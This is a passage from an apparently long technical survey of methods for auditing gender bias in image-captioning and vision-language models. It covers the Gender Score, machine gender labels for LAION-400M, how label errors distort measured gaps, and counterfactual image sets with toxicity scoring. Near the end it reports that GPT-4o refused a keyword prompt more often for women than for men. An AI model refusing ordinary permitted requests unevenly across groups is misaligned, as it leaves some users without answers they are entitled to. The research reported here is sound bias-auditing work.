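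In Transformer's captions, for example, the average similarity to the objects is 0.062 for men and 0.033 for women, which gives the ratio of 0.65 in the table. With similarities this low, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the formula barely changes the starting probability. If GPT-2 gave both genders a starting probability of 0.18 and the classifier's confidence was 0.6, the revised probabilities would be 0.196 and 0.188, close to the published averages of 0.194 and 0.187, and the ratio would be 0.51. The similarity for men is nearly twice that for women, but this difference barely affects the final score, so a Gender Score near 0.50 is not evidence that a captioning model is unbiased.

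The results for individual objects look very different. For skateboards, the Gender Score ratio ranges from 0.88 to 0.98 across captioning models, and simple counting gives 0.89 to 0.97. Sabir and Padró take this agreement as support for their score. But a ratio of 0.96 would require the score for men to be 24 times the score for women, and in their published examples the two scores for an object are usually within a few hundredths of each other. The skateboard ratios probably also reflect how many captions mention each gender, which would partly explain why they agree with simple counting.

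The two methods agree less well on kitchens, where counting shows no strong bias. Oscar's ratio is 0.58 by counting and 0.42 by the Gender Score, so the direction of the bias reverses. It also reverses for AoANet (0.51 and 0.46) and VilBERT (0.47 and 0.53). The paper does not indicate which method is right in these cases.

The masked version gives a higher ratio than counting for all seven models. Sabir and Padró conclude that the masked version measures gender bias "more accurately", especially when a person's gender isn't obvious in the image or when the captioning model has inferred the gender from an object. They didn't compare the guesses with gender labels, so the higher ratios could equally be less accurate. In COCO's crowd-labelled subset, about 70% of the images show men. The ratios from counting (0.66 to 0.69) and from the masked version (0.67 to 0.76) are both near that figure.

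The two columns also cover different numbers of captions. For Transformer, counting found 1,200 captions, 792 about men and 408 about women, while the masked version produced only 833 predictions. For the other models, the masked version also covers only 65% to 70% as many captions as counting does. Some of the difference in ratios could therefore come from which captions were left out.

Sabir and Padró count 930 mentions of men and 291 of women in the human captions, a ratio of 0.76. All seven models have lower ratios by counting, so their captions are less skewed towards men overall. The models mention women between 1.06 and 1.40 times as often as the human captions do. Sabir and Padró call this "leakage" and attribute it to associations such as that between women and food. It could also arise if human annotators used neutral words for some women whom the models called women, and the counts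 alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

### What the image adds

GPT-2 fills in "man" for 70% to 80% of the captions without any information from the image classifiers. Adding the objects the classifiers detect lowers this share by two to eight points for six of the seven captioning models and raises it by one point for VilBERT. Most of the masked Gender Score's lean towards men is therefore present before the calculation uses the image.

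GPT-2's choice of "man" can still depend on the image, because the rest of the caption describes it. A sentence about a skateboard contains much of the same information as a classifier's output "skateboard", and some of GPT-2's guesses are probably correct for this reason. But if the captions already name the relevant objects, the classifiers add little, and the score mainly tests what GPT-2 and Sentence-BERT associate with those words.

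BERT's ratios, from 0.73 to 0.76, hardly vary between captioning models. Sabir and Padró report that their method and BERT give similar results where an association is strong, but that BERT has trouble when a caption offers unusually little or much context. In one example, a person sits on a couch with two laptops, and the word "couch" makes BERT favour "woman", while the Gender Score is 0.25 for both genders. Examples like this show that the methods can differ, but they can't establish that one is better without the correct gender for each image.

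### "Not bounded by any dataset"

In their appendix, Sabir and Padró describe their method as "not bounded by any dataset" and suitable for other tasks too. This is correct in the sense that someone with a folder of unlabelled hospital photographs could run a captioning model, the classifiers, GPT-2 and Sentence-BERT on them and obtain a score. Measures that use COCO's human captions or gender labels would need someone to annotate the photographs first.

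The evidence that the score is meaningful outside COCO is much weaker. The paper tests all seven captioning models on COCO images. For a second photograph collection, Flickr30K, it reports only the similarities between objects and gender words in the human captions, not Gender Scores for generated captions. One of the three classifiers, Faster R-CNN, was trained on COCO, so even in new photographs it can name only COCO's 80 object categories. The other two can name objects outside that list.

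The classifiers may also perform differently on images of men and women. *Vision Language Models Performing Zero Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups* (2023) found such differences in how models recognise objects and other concepts. It did not test the Gender Score's classifiers, but if one of them missed handbags more often when a man was carrying them, the score would undercount cases that contradict the stereotype.

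Many gender cues are not objects. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023) found that COCO and Open Images are full of cues that a classifier can use to predict gender, from the average colour of an image to people's poses and positions. A captioning model could output "woman" because of a pose or a colour, and a score based on object names would not detect this.

The Gender Score depends most on the text used to train the measuring models. If GPT-2 and Sentence-BERT associate hospital scrubs with women, captions about scrubs will score as leaning towards women whether or not the captioning model shares the association. This showed in the object-word comparison, where the average ratio for the same COCO captions ranged from 0.48 to 0.59 depending on the embedding model. Associations in web text are no more neutral a standard than COCO's human captions. *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation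 Metrics for Image Captioning* points out that models that judge captions can even score the wrong gender word for an image higher than the right one.

Removing gender associations from the measuring models is not a simple solution. When Sabir and Padró used the version of GloVe with reduced gender associations, they noticed racial associations instead, with "black" closer to the words for people than "white" was.

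### The Twitter case study

The only test of the Gender Score outside photograph collections uses text from Twitter profiles, with gender labels for the users. The test uses no images, so a program picks a keyword from each text to take the place of the object. The Gender Score gave an overall ratio towards men of 0.50, while counting the labels gave 0.55.

Sabir and Padró report a strong association of women with "novel", "beauty" and "hometown", and a more frequent association of men with "gaming", "coffee" and "inspiration". The scores for individual texts support this unevenly:

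| Text | Score for "man" | Score for "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| The author of novels full of family drama and romance | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Someone who left their hometown | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| The writer of a beauty blog who also likes metal music | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| A fan of anything to do with gaming | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| An invitation to get coffee | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Someone who can't find their left sock | 0.10 | 0.19 |

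The lost sock's score leans more strongly towards women than the beauty blog's, and the difference for gaming is only 0.01. The case study shows that the formula can run on text from another source, but not that it measures bias there. It also has no captions or images, so it can't support the claim that the score works for captioning models in other domains.

### Associations are not errors

The Gender Score can show which gender a caption fits according to the measuring models, but not whether the caption is wrong about the person. For example, two captioning models might describe the same 100 photographs of people with motorcycles, 80 of men and 20 of women. One gets every gender right. The other calls 20 of the men women and all 20 women men, so 40 of its captions are wrong. Both write "man" 80 times and "woman" 20 times, so their Gender Scores will be identical if their captions are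 otherwise the same and the classifiers don't distinguish between the motorcycles.

The masked version would not distinguish the two models either, because it removes the only word on which they differ. A gender error rate would distinguish them, but it requires a gender label for each photograph, which the Gender Score was meant to avoid.

Sabir and Padró acknowledge several other limitations. The score relies heavily on the similarity between captions and objects, so an unusually high or low similarity can distort it. The pretrained models have biases of their own, and a classifier may name an object that isn't in the image. The score is meant to isolate the effect of the object, but words that don't name objects can also affect it. In one tennis photograph, "sitting" and "holding" pulled the result towards women. When the similarity between caption and object is zero or negative, the method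 uses only GPT-2, as happened for the caption with "woman" in an example with a wine bottle. The method also treats gender as two categories.

A more modest use of the Gender Score would be to decide which captions people should check first. If a caption contains "man" and the score strongly favours "man" for the objects in the photograph, the captioning model may have relied on those objects. A person could then check the word against the photograph. Sabir and Padró did not test this use, but they recommend their score as an addition to counting objects and genders, not as a replacement.

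Other researchers don't seem to have widely adopted the Gender Score, and there is no obvious independent replication, even though its code is public. The passage on bias in *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (2024) covers bias amplification, gender error, gender ratio, LIC and ImageCaptioner2, but not the Gender Score, which appeared the year before.

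## Labelling the gender of people in web images by machine

Unlike the Gender Score, a gender error rate requires gender labels, which web images rarely have. Researchers have paid people to label a sample of web images and trained classifiers to label whole collections.

### PHASE, a hand-labelled sample

Garcia and colleagues collected the PHASE labels for web images from Google Conceptual Captions. Besides judging gender, workers chose an activity for each person, this time looking at the whole photograph. They marked 42.8% of the women and 21.0% of the men as posing, and 5.1% of the women and 26.9% of the men as doing sports.

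COCO has no such count of how often each gender poses in its photographs, apart from what the captions mention. If a captioning model used "posing" for twice as many women as men in these images, it would match the workers' judgement. But the workers could see each person's gender, so stereotypes may have influenced the activity labels too.

Garcia and colleagues used PHASE to test two captioning models trained on Conceptual Captions. OFA gave the wrong gender in 4.3% of its captions and ClipCap in 7.9%. The published results don't include separate error rates for women and men, so they don't show the gap between the two.

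The team's LIC scores use the alt text as the human captions. $\text{LIC}_M$ is the plain accuracy of the gender classifier, so chance is 50 instead of 25. The classifier was right for 74.7% of OFA's captions and 76.7% of ClipCap's, 2.0 and 2.7 points more than for the alt text. Accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 3.7 points for OFA and 1.8 for ClipCap, so the evidence for amplification is weak. The baseline is also unusual, because a program had replaced names in the alt text with general words, such as "actor" for "Harrison Ford".

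### Labels for 199.9 million people

Several versions of CLIP were trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web images with alt text. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues labelled the perceived gender of 199.9 million people in these images. Collecting three human judgements per person would take about 1.7 million hours and cost nearly $17 million, at the speed and wages assumed earlier for COCO's crowd labels.

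The object detector YOLO11 first drew a box around each person it found, 276.8 million in all. One annotator checked 200 images and judged the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. Another 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% had at least one person without a box. Like many such detectors, YOLO11 was trained on COCO's annotations to find people.

Many of the people were too small to label. To find a minimum size, Girrbach and colleagues took 1,286 people from PHASE, shrank the pictures in steps and compared a model's answers with the human labels. Accuracy reached 90% once the shorter side of the box around a person measured 30 pixels. They discarded every box with a side below 30 pixels, about 77 million in total. Almost 10% of the labels for the smallest remaining people may still be wrong.

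Three vision-language models, InternVL3-2B, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6-7B, then labelled a sample of 3 million boxes. The possible labels were "male", "female", "mixed" (the box contains both men and women) and "unclear" (no person, or no visible sign of gender). The models were prompted to name a gender only if sure.

All three models gave the same answer for about 2.2 million boxes. From these, Girrbach and colleagues drew 25,000 boxes each for "male", "female" and "unclear". LLaVA hardly ever answered "mixed", so they replaced it with Qwen2.5-VL for that category, and added 6,003 boxes on which only two of the three models agreed to reach 25,000. They trained a classifier based on SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, on 80,000 of the 100,000 boxes and used it to label everyone in the collection.

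According to these labels, 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, or 1.2 men for each woman, compared with 2.0 in COCO. About 64.5 million images have only one detected person, and these are the easiest to use in a captioning test. Xiang and colleagues' balanced COCO test set had 2,130 images.

Girrbach and colleagues also had a larger model, InternVL3-8B, write a description of each person. Words related to crime appeared in nearly three times as many descriptions of men as of women, though in no more than 0.3% of descriptions for any group. They point out that bias from the model is hard to separate from differences between the photographs. With machine labels, researchers can compare millions of captions by gender, but they can't tell whether a man would have received a different caption from a woman in the same scene.

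### What the accuracy figures measure

The classifier agreed with the labels for 97.2% of the 10,000 boxes in its test split. These boxes come from the same 100,000 as the training boxes, so nearly all of them are cases on which three models had already agreed. The models are more likely to disagree about people with hidden faces or unusual clothes, and the filter removes those cases from the test. If the classifier were right for 97.2% of the boxes the models agreed on but only 80% of the others, its accuracy on the whole sample would be about 93%, since the models disagreed on about 27% of it.

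All three models can give a person the same wrong gender label, as COCO's crowd workers can, and a classifier that makes the same mistake is then scored as correct.

In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a filter can flatter a labeller. They generated 6,000 images with prompts such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer", and two annotators labelled them by hand. In 12.5% of the images the annotators could not assign a gender, for example because the picture showed several people or no face. Lyu and colleagues then tested automatic labellers on the same images. "Clear images kept" is the share of images with a visible gender that the labeller did not discard:

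| Labeller | Clear images kept (%) | Accuracy on men (%) | Accuracy on women (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.0 | 97.5 | 90.2 | 95.5 |
| CLIP, confident answers only | 19.1 | 99.7 | 94.3 | 98.2 |
| FairFace | 98.4 | 98.7 | 88.3 | 95.8 |
| CLIP with face detection and cropping | 97.5 | 99.0 | 92.4 | 97.1 |

Keeping only CLIP's confident answers raised its accuracy to 98.2%, the highest of all, but discarded four fifths of the usable images, and the rest were not a fair sample. For one image generator, this labeller overestimated the imbalance between men and women by 27%, while plain CLIP was off by 5% despite its lower accuracy.

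The comparisons with human labels are therefore more informative than the 97.2% figure. Girrbach and colleagues' classifier agreed with people's labels of perceived gender 95% of the time on PHASE and 90% of the time on FACET, another image collection.

Girrbach and colleagues attribute the lower figure to errors in FACET's own labels. Predictions from several other models also differed from 10% to 13% of those labels, and on inspection some of the labels looked wrong. FACET surely contains mistakes, but the estimate of about 10% label noise assumes the models are right in nearly every case where they differ from the labels. Models that rely on the same cues could also make the same mistakes.

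Two people labelled 648 images that the classifier had already labelled. They never said "male" where the classifier said "female", or the reverse. This is good evidence that outright swaps are uncommon, but it doesn't show that they are rare enough for measuring small gaps. Even if all 648 images had shown a clear gender, a swap rate of almost 0.5% could have produced none.

When the annotators and the classifier disagreed, the annotators had labelled the person "unclear" or "mixed" and the classifier had labelled them male or female. Girrbach and colleagues found that the classifier sometimes used clothing and other context to assign a gender to someone who was mostly hidden.

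### Predicting bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion

Labels for the whole collection let Girrbach and colleagues test how closely a model's gender associations follow its training data. They used 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they selected the images that had the word in their alt text and showed only men or only women, then calculated the share showing women.

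They measured CLIP's association for a word $c$ with a set $F$ of images of women and a set $M$ of images of men:

$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in F} \cos(x,c) - \text{mean}_{y \in M} \cos(y,c)}{\text{stddev}_{w \in F \cup M} \cos(w,c)}$$

A positive value means the word's embedding is closer, on average, to the images of women. They also used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate 100 images per word and counted how many showed women.

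Girrbach and colleagues fitted a straight line to the training data's shares. It predicted 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on which images they used for $F$ and $M$, and 63% to 64% for Stable Diffusion. They summarise this as 60% to 70% of gender bias. The percentage describes how well the data predict which words lean towards which gender, not how much of the bias would be removed by balancing the data.

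Using similar labellers may also have raised the correlation for Stable Diffusion. InternVL3-2B labelled the generated pictures and was one of the three models whose agreement defined the labels for the training data. If both labellers tend to label people in hospital scrubs as women, "nurse" will lean further towards women in both measurements.

Neither model writes captions. The finding makes it plausible that captioning models also learn gender associations from how often words and genders occur together, but it does not show how often those models name the wrong gender.

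### Label errors unrelated to the caption

Whether labels that are 95% correct are good enough for an audit depends on what the audit counts and which people the labeller mislabels.

The simplest case is a count that needs the labels only to sort images into men and women, such as how many captions mention a smile. Let $a$ be the share of people labelled "man" who are women, and $b$ the share of people labelled "woman" who are men. If the label errors are independent of what the captions mention,

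$$\text{measured difference} = (1 - a - b) \times \text{true difference}$$

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) derive the corresponding limit on the error in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*. Suppose captions mention a smile for 12% of women and 10% of men, and the gender labels are correct for 95% of the images in each labelled group. The measured rates are then 11.9% and 10.1%, so the difference shrinks from 2.0 percentage points to 1.8. A gender gap in caption accuracy shrinks in the same way if people judge whether each caption is right and the machine labels are used only to sort the images by gender.

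In a fully automatic audit, the label also determines which gender word counts as wrong. A correct caption then becomes an error whenever the label is wrong. Take a captioning model that always names a gender and is wrong for 1% of men and 3% of women:

| Labels | Measured error on "men" (%) | Measured error on "women" (%) | Measured gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
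| 5% of "men" and 5% of "women" wrong | 5.8 | 7.8 | −2.0 |
| 7% of "men" and 3% of "women" wrong | 7.7 | 5.9 | 1.8 |

With equal shares of wrong labels for both genders, both error rates are much too high, but the gap between them is correct. With unequal shares, the gap reverses, even though average label accuracy is unchanged.

Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that unequal shares are common, since every labeller they tested was less accurate on women than on men. Suppose a captioning model describes 1,000 men and 1,000 women without a single gender error, and plain CLIP labels the images with the accuracy in the table above. The audit's error rates would be 9.2% on men and 2.8% on women, and the 6.4-point gap would come entirely from the labels. Girrbach and colleagues' classifier looks much more even, labelling 96% of the men and 97% of the women correctly on its own test split, but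 that split contains few difficult cases.

Neutral captions can distort the gap even when the labels are equally accurate for both genders. On COCO, Idefics3 named a gender more often for women than for men. If 5% of the labels in each group had been wrong, its gap of −1.69 points would have come out as about −0.8. Idefics3 would usually caption a woman wrongly labelled "man" with "woman", which would count as an error on a man. It would more often give a neutral caption to a man wrongly labelled "woman", and neutral captions never count as errors.

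### Label errors shared with the captioning model

The calculations so far assume that the labeller and the captioning model make their mistakes on different people. When both make the same mistake about the same person, the error disappears from the results. Suppose a captioning model describes 30 of 1,000 women as men, an error rate of 3.0%, and the labeller's only mistakes are on 20 of those 30 women. Those 20 captions now count as correct descriptions of men. Among the 980 people still labelled "woman", 10 captions are wrong, so the measured error rate is about 1.0%. If the true error rate on 1,000 men is 1.0%, the measured gap falls from two percentage points to almost zero.

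In this example, the labels for the women are 98% correct. An audit using these labels would measure the gap less accurately than one in which 5% of the labels in each group were wrong at random.

Some sharing is likely because models can learn gender from much more than a person's face or body. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers on altered photographs to find out which cues are available. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random image of a woman a higher "female" score than a random image of a man. Guessing gives 50%. On COCO they found:

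| What the classifier receives | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4 |
| The person on a black background | 92.7 |
| The photograph with the person's outline blacked out | 79.6 |
| A list of the labelled objects | 75.4 |
| The photograph with a rectangle over the person | 70.8 |
| The average amounts of red, green and blue | 58.0 |

Colour probably helps because many photographs of men show grassy sports fields. The gender labels came from captions, so if annotators guessed a hidden person's gender from the setting, the background may look more informative than it is.

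Because of results like these, Meister and colleagues question what a gender classifier predicts. If a picture shows someone holding an umbrella, the classifier's output may depend more on which gender is more likely to hold an umbrella than on the gender of the person in the picture.

Cropping should reduce the problem, since removing the background hardly lowered the AUC. Girrbach and colleagues' classifier receives only the box around the person, which excludes most of a garage or kitchen. But the box around a woman repairing a motorcycle still contains her overalls, the tool in her hand and part of the engine. If her face is hidden, the classifier should answer "unclear". In the check of 648 images, it sometimes named a gender from clothing instead, and a captioning model may well do the same.

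Using several models offers limited protection against labelling errors, because the models can make the same mistakes. Girrbach and colleagues picked models with different language components and training data so that they would be less likely to share tendencies. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two language models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. In an extreme case, two models with no publicly stated connection agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Vision models could share errors for similar reasons. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points to developers who train on the same public collections, such as COCO, or build on the same base model.

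Phi-3.5-Vision helped to create the LAION-400M labels, and it is also one of the captioning models that Xiang and colleagues tested. An audit of Phi-3.5-Vision with those labels would compare its captions with answers it had helped to select.

Labelling errors linked to the caption can also create a difference where none exists. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) describes this for loans, where a method that infers people's group from their neighbourhood can exaggerate the disparity in approvals. For captions, suppose 100 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women appear with motorcycles, and a captioning model mentions every motorcycle. If the labeller mislabels 20 of the women with motorcycles as men, captions mention motorcycles for 11.8% of the people labelled men and 8.2% of those labelled women, and the audit would wrongly report gender-to-context bias in the model.

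Zhu and colleagues propose a way to correct for labelling errors without human labels. It uses three labellers and calculates how often each is wrong from the frequency of every pattern of answers, such as two for "man" and one for "woman". The calculation assumes that, for people of the same gender, one labeller's mistakes don't make another's more likely. Three models that all rely on overalls to judge gender would violate this assumption, and the method would count their shared mistakes as correct.

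People who look at the images can catch such mistakes if they don't rely on the same cues. For *EquiSteer* (2026), which tests a way to make image generators fairer, two annotators labelled 600 generated images for gender, race or eyeglasses without seeing the CLIP classifier's labels. This was done to check whether disagreements between CLIP and people push the reported gap in one direction, which overall accuracy doesn't show. A sample checked this way can also be used to statistically correct the machine-labelled result.

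## Image sets that differ only in the gender of the person

Even with perfect gender labels, a model may caption photographs of men and women differently because the photographs differ in other ways. A counterfactual image set is meant to rule out this explanation by showing the same scene several times, with only a chosen attribute of the person changed.

For the garage example, the set would contain two pictures, one of a woman and one of a man, with the same motorcycle, tools and pose. Suppose a captioning model writes "A man repairing a motorcycle" for the man and "A woman posing next to a motorcycle" for the woman. The man's caption is the baseline for the woman's, so the comparison needs no human-written caption. If both people wear the same overalls, truthful captions should differ only in the gender word.

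The researcher knows the intended gender of each person from the prompt used to generate the picture, but still has to choose a rule for comparing the captions, such as counting words about competence. However, a matched pair can't reveal a mistake that the model makes on both pictures. If the model wrongly describes both the male and the female mechanic as "posing", the difference is zero.

### Generating or editing the pictures

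*SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) generated whole pictures. The researchers combined 260 occupations with terms for race, gender and physical characteristics to make prompts such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor". Changing one word of a prompt normally changes the rest of the picture too, including the room. To prevent this, they used the Prompt-to-Prompt technique with the image generator Stable Diffusion.

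Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in many small steps. At each step, cross-attention maps link the words of the prompt to regions of the picture. Prompt-to-Prompt reuses the maps from one prompt for the others, which keeps the layout the same. Sharing the maps for more steps makes the pictures more alike but limits how much the person can change. The right number of steps varies, so the team picked it at random and made 100 versions of every set.

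The team generated 5.4 million pictures and kept 170,832, about 3%. One filter removed sexual content. Others used CLIP to discard pictures that didn't match their prompt or each other, as well as sets in which too few pictures clearly showed the intended attributes. In a manual check of 100 sets that varied race and gender, 97.5% of the pictures matched their prompts after filtering, up from 90.8% before the last filter.

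The collection has three parts:

- 7,936 sets of 12 pictures, covering six races and two genders
- 5,052 sets of 10 pictures, covering five physical characteristics (skinny, obese, young, old and tattooed) and two genders
- 836 sets of 30 pictures, covering race and physical characteristics but not gender

The first two parts contain 72,876 pairs of a man and a woman who share a scene and the other attribute.

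Smith and colleagues instead edited real photographs from COCO, choosing those with one person and a clear gender label derived from the captions. They cropped each photograph to the box around the person and gave the crop to InstructPix2Pix, an image editor that follows written instructions such as "Turn this person into a woman". They then pasted the edited crop back, leaving everything outside the box unchanged. They made both a male and a female edit of each photograph, whatever the person's original gender, so both pictures in a pair are edited.

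CLIP recognised the intended gender in only 83.9% of the edited pictures, compared with the correct gender in 93.6% of the original photographs. To remove failed edits, Smith and colleagues found the people whose CLIP embeddings were most similar to each edited person's. They kept an edit only if enough of these neighbours came from real photographs and enough had the intended gender. This left 3,973 of the 11,541 photographs, or 7,946 edited pictures, and raised CLIP's accuracy on the edits to 95.5%.

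These pairs need no human captions as a baseline, but they still use COCO's scenes, its boxes around people and labels derived from its captions. SocialCounterfactuals uses none of these. Like the set by Smith and colleagues, it was built to test image search with models such as CLIP, not captioning.

### Testing models with 57 million responses

*Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) applied SocialCounterfactuals to models that generate text. It tested five open models (two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, BakLLaVA, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-Gemma) on all 171,000 pictures, and GPT-4o on 26,000 of them. The open models alone produced over 57 million responses.

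Few of these responses are captions. Only one of the five main prompts, "Describe", is a request for a description of the picture. The others are requests for a backstory, a self-description in the person's voice, five keywords for the person's characteristics, or five for their personality. Further prompts are for stories, more keywords and ratings. About 5 million of the 57 million responses are descriptions, and half of those were generated with an added instruction not to judge people by their appearance.

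The main score, MaxToxicity, is the highest toxicity in a set minus the lowest. For a set $c$ showing the groups $A$,

$$\text{MaxToxicity}_c = \max_{a \in A} t(x_{c,a}) - \min_{a \in A} t(x_{c,a})$$

where $x_{c,a}$ is the response to the picture of group $a$ and $t$ is its toxicity between 0 and 1, as estimated by an online service called Perspective. In one published example, BakLLaVA gave personality keywords for chess players of different genders and body types. Four responses scored 0.02, 0.02, 0.85 and 0.10, so the MaxToxicity of these four pictures is 0.85 − 0.02 = 0.83. When three of the researchers judged a sample of 50 responses, their answers agreed closely with Perspective if scores above 0.3 counted as toxic.

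Average MaxToxicity was much lower than in this example:

| Model | Describe, sets of 10 (physical characteristics and gender) | Describe, sets of 12 (race and gender) | Describe, sets of 30 (race and physical characteristics) | Characteristics keywords, sets of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
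| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The open models' plain descriptions differed less within a set than their keywords about the person did. The worst sets scored well above the average. For example, with the characteristics prompt, a tenth of BakLLaVA's race-and-gender sets scored 0.30 or more.

### Why an unbiased model scores above zero

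The open models generated text partly at random, so their responses to the same picture can vary. If the twelve scores differ at all, the highest exceeds the lowest and MaxToxicity is positive.

Suppose a model gives harsh answers, with a toxicity of 0.40, to 1% of pictures regardless of who is in them, and its other answers score 0.02. A set with at least one harsh answer has a MaxToxicity of 0.38. By chance, 9.6% of sets of 10 include a harsh answer, as do 11.4% of sets of 12 and 26.0% of sets of 30. The average MaxToxicity would be about 0.04, 0.04 and 0.10, although the model treats every group alike. The 90th percentile, which Howard and colleagues also report, would rise from 0 for sets of 10 to 0.38 for sets of 12.

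For all six models, the average in the published results for descriptions never falls as the sets get larger. The three kinds of set also differ in the attributes they show, so chance may not be the whole explanation. But scores for different kinds of set can't be compared without a correction.

A control would be to collect twelve responses to one picture and calculate the same difference. A stricter control would use twelve pictures of different people of the same race and gender in the same scene, since small irrelevant changes to a picture can also change the response. Only the amount by which the difference in the real sets exceeds the difference in the control would count as bias. Making the model always choose its most probable word would remove the variation between responses to the same picture, but not the variation caused by irrelevant changes to the picture.

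Smith and colleagues ran a control of this kind for a similar score, MaxSkew, which measures how far the gender balance of the top search results differs from that of the whole collection. On COCO images with equal numbers of men and women, CLIP scored 0.24 for the top 25 results, while a random ranking scored 0.14.

For gender alone, a researcher could avoid most of the problem with a simpler measure, the average of the woman's score minus the man's across the 72,876 pairs. Chance differences would be positive in some pairs and negative in others, so they would largely cancel. They don't cancel in MaxToxicity because it can't be negative.

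Howard and colleagues acknowledge that MaxToxicity doesn't show which groups receive the more toxic text, so they also counted which pictures led to the most toxic responses. In the race-and-gender sets, Black people appear in a sixth of the pictures, but those pictures accounted for 40% to 50% of responses above the 90th percentile for toxicity. In the other sets that vary gender, obese people appear in a fifth of the pictures, but those pictures accounted for 60% to 80%. Chance can't explain these differences, but they concern race and body size, so a high MaxToxicity in a race-and-gender set is not evidence of gender bias on its own.

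### Flirtation, competence and stereotypes

Perspective also estimates how flirtatious a text is, and gender affected this score more than it affected toxicity. For plain descriptions in the race-and-gender sets, the average difference between the highest and lowest flirtation scores was 0.29 to 0.37, several times the figures for toxicity. Pictures of women produced most of the highest scores. The models may have described women's looks more suggestively, or the word "woman" itself may raise Perspective's score. Hiding the gender words before scoring, as LIC does, would help separate these explanations.

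Howard and colleagues measured competence by counting words from a published list in the responses to the characteristics prompt. All the open models produced the fewest such words for pictures of obese and old people. Three of them also produced fewer for pictures of tattooed men than for most other groups.

The same team had found clearer gender differences in a smaller study, *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals* (2024). They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B for keywords describing "people like the person in this image", across 141 occupations. White men had the highest count of competence words 29% of the time, although they were one of twelve groups. White male doctors received nearly twice as many competence words as White female doctors. Men scored higher than women among Asian and Indian people, but women scored higher among Black, Latino and Middle Eastern people,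 so averaging over race would have hidden part of the pattern.

To find stereotyped words, Howard and colleagues combined the responses to all five main prompts and compared how often each word appeared for one group and for the others. For a word $w$ and a group $D$,

$$s(w) = \log_2 \frac{\text{freq}(w, D) / N(D)}{\text{freq}(w, \text{others}) / N(\text{others})}$$

where freq is the number of times the word appears and $N$ is the total number of words. A word that appears 40 times per million words for one group and 10 times per million for the others has a score of 2. The team kept words with a score of at least 1, which means at least twice as frequent, and had a GPT-4 model pick out those that might express a stereotype.

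The resulting words for Black men included "rapper" and "jail", and those for Black women included "bossy" and "sassy". In a sample of 300 words, people had also marked 82% of the words that the GPT-4 model picked, but the model picked only 29% of all the words people marked. The published lists therefore probably leave out many stereotypes. They also include words such as "dreadlocks" and "braids", which may just describe what Stable Diffusion drew.

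The models mostly gave similar answers for every group when asked to score people from 1 to 10 on job performance, competence, friendliness and first impression, or to suggest a salary. Obese people tended to get lower scores than thin people, but there was little evidence of a gender difference in job performance scores within either body type.

Howard and colleagues also tested how much of the toxicity comes from the language model inside each system. They replaced the picture with a sentence such as "You are looking at a picture of a Black female doctor". The resulting MaxToxicity scores correlated with those for pictures at 0.50 to 0.77, so the language model probably contributes a good deal.

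Telling a model not to judge people by their appearance didn't work reliably. In the image sets that vary physical characteristics and gender, one such instruction cut the 90th percentile for characteristics keywords from 0.39 to 0.18 with LLaVA-1.5-13B but raised it from 0.30 to 0.38 with LLaVA-Gemma.

### Real photographs and refusals

To check whether generated pictures had caused these results, Howard and colleagues gave the five open models the characteristics prompt with 4,934 real photographs from the PATA collection. The photographs are labeled by race, gender and age but aren't matched, so MaxToxicity can't be calculated. The team instead compared the 90th percentile of toxicity for each group.

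BakLLaVA again had the highest toxicity, at 0.22 for Black women and 0.25 for Black men, compared with 0.14 to 0.17 for the other groups. Howard and colleagues report that all five models produced the most toxic text for Black people, though for LLaVA-1.5-13B the groups range only from 0.09 to 0.11. The check supports the finding about race for most of the models. It provides little evidence about gender, because toxicity for men and women of the same race never differs by more than 0.03, and it includes no plain descriptions.

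GPT-4o's low toxicity is partly due to refusals. It declined to give characteristics keywords more often for some groups than for others:

| Person shown | Refusals, men (%) | Refusals, women (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Obese | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Tattooed | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Old | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Young | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Skinny | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The refusal rate was higher for women in all five rows, averaging 2.1% for women and 1.4% for men. A refusal contains nothing toxic, so it lowers a toxicity score but leaves the user without an answer. An audit should report refusals separately for each group. In the earlier study, GPT-4 Vision refused a similar request for 23.4% of obese men and 21.1% of obese women.

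### Occupations and activities

Other image sets test whether a person's gender changes the job or activity a model attributes to them. These tests resemble the "repairing" and "posing" example, but they use fixed answers instead of captions. PAIRS, which Fraser and Kiritchenko published in 2024, has 200 generated images of different people in very similar scenes. For someone in hospital scrubs, the question is whether the person is a doctor or a nurse.

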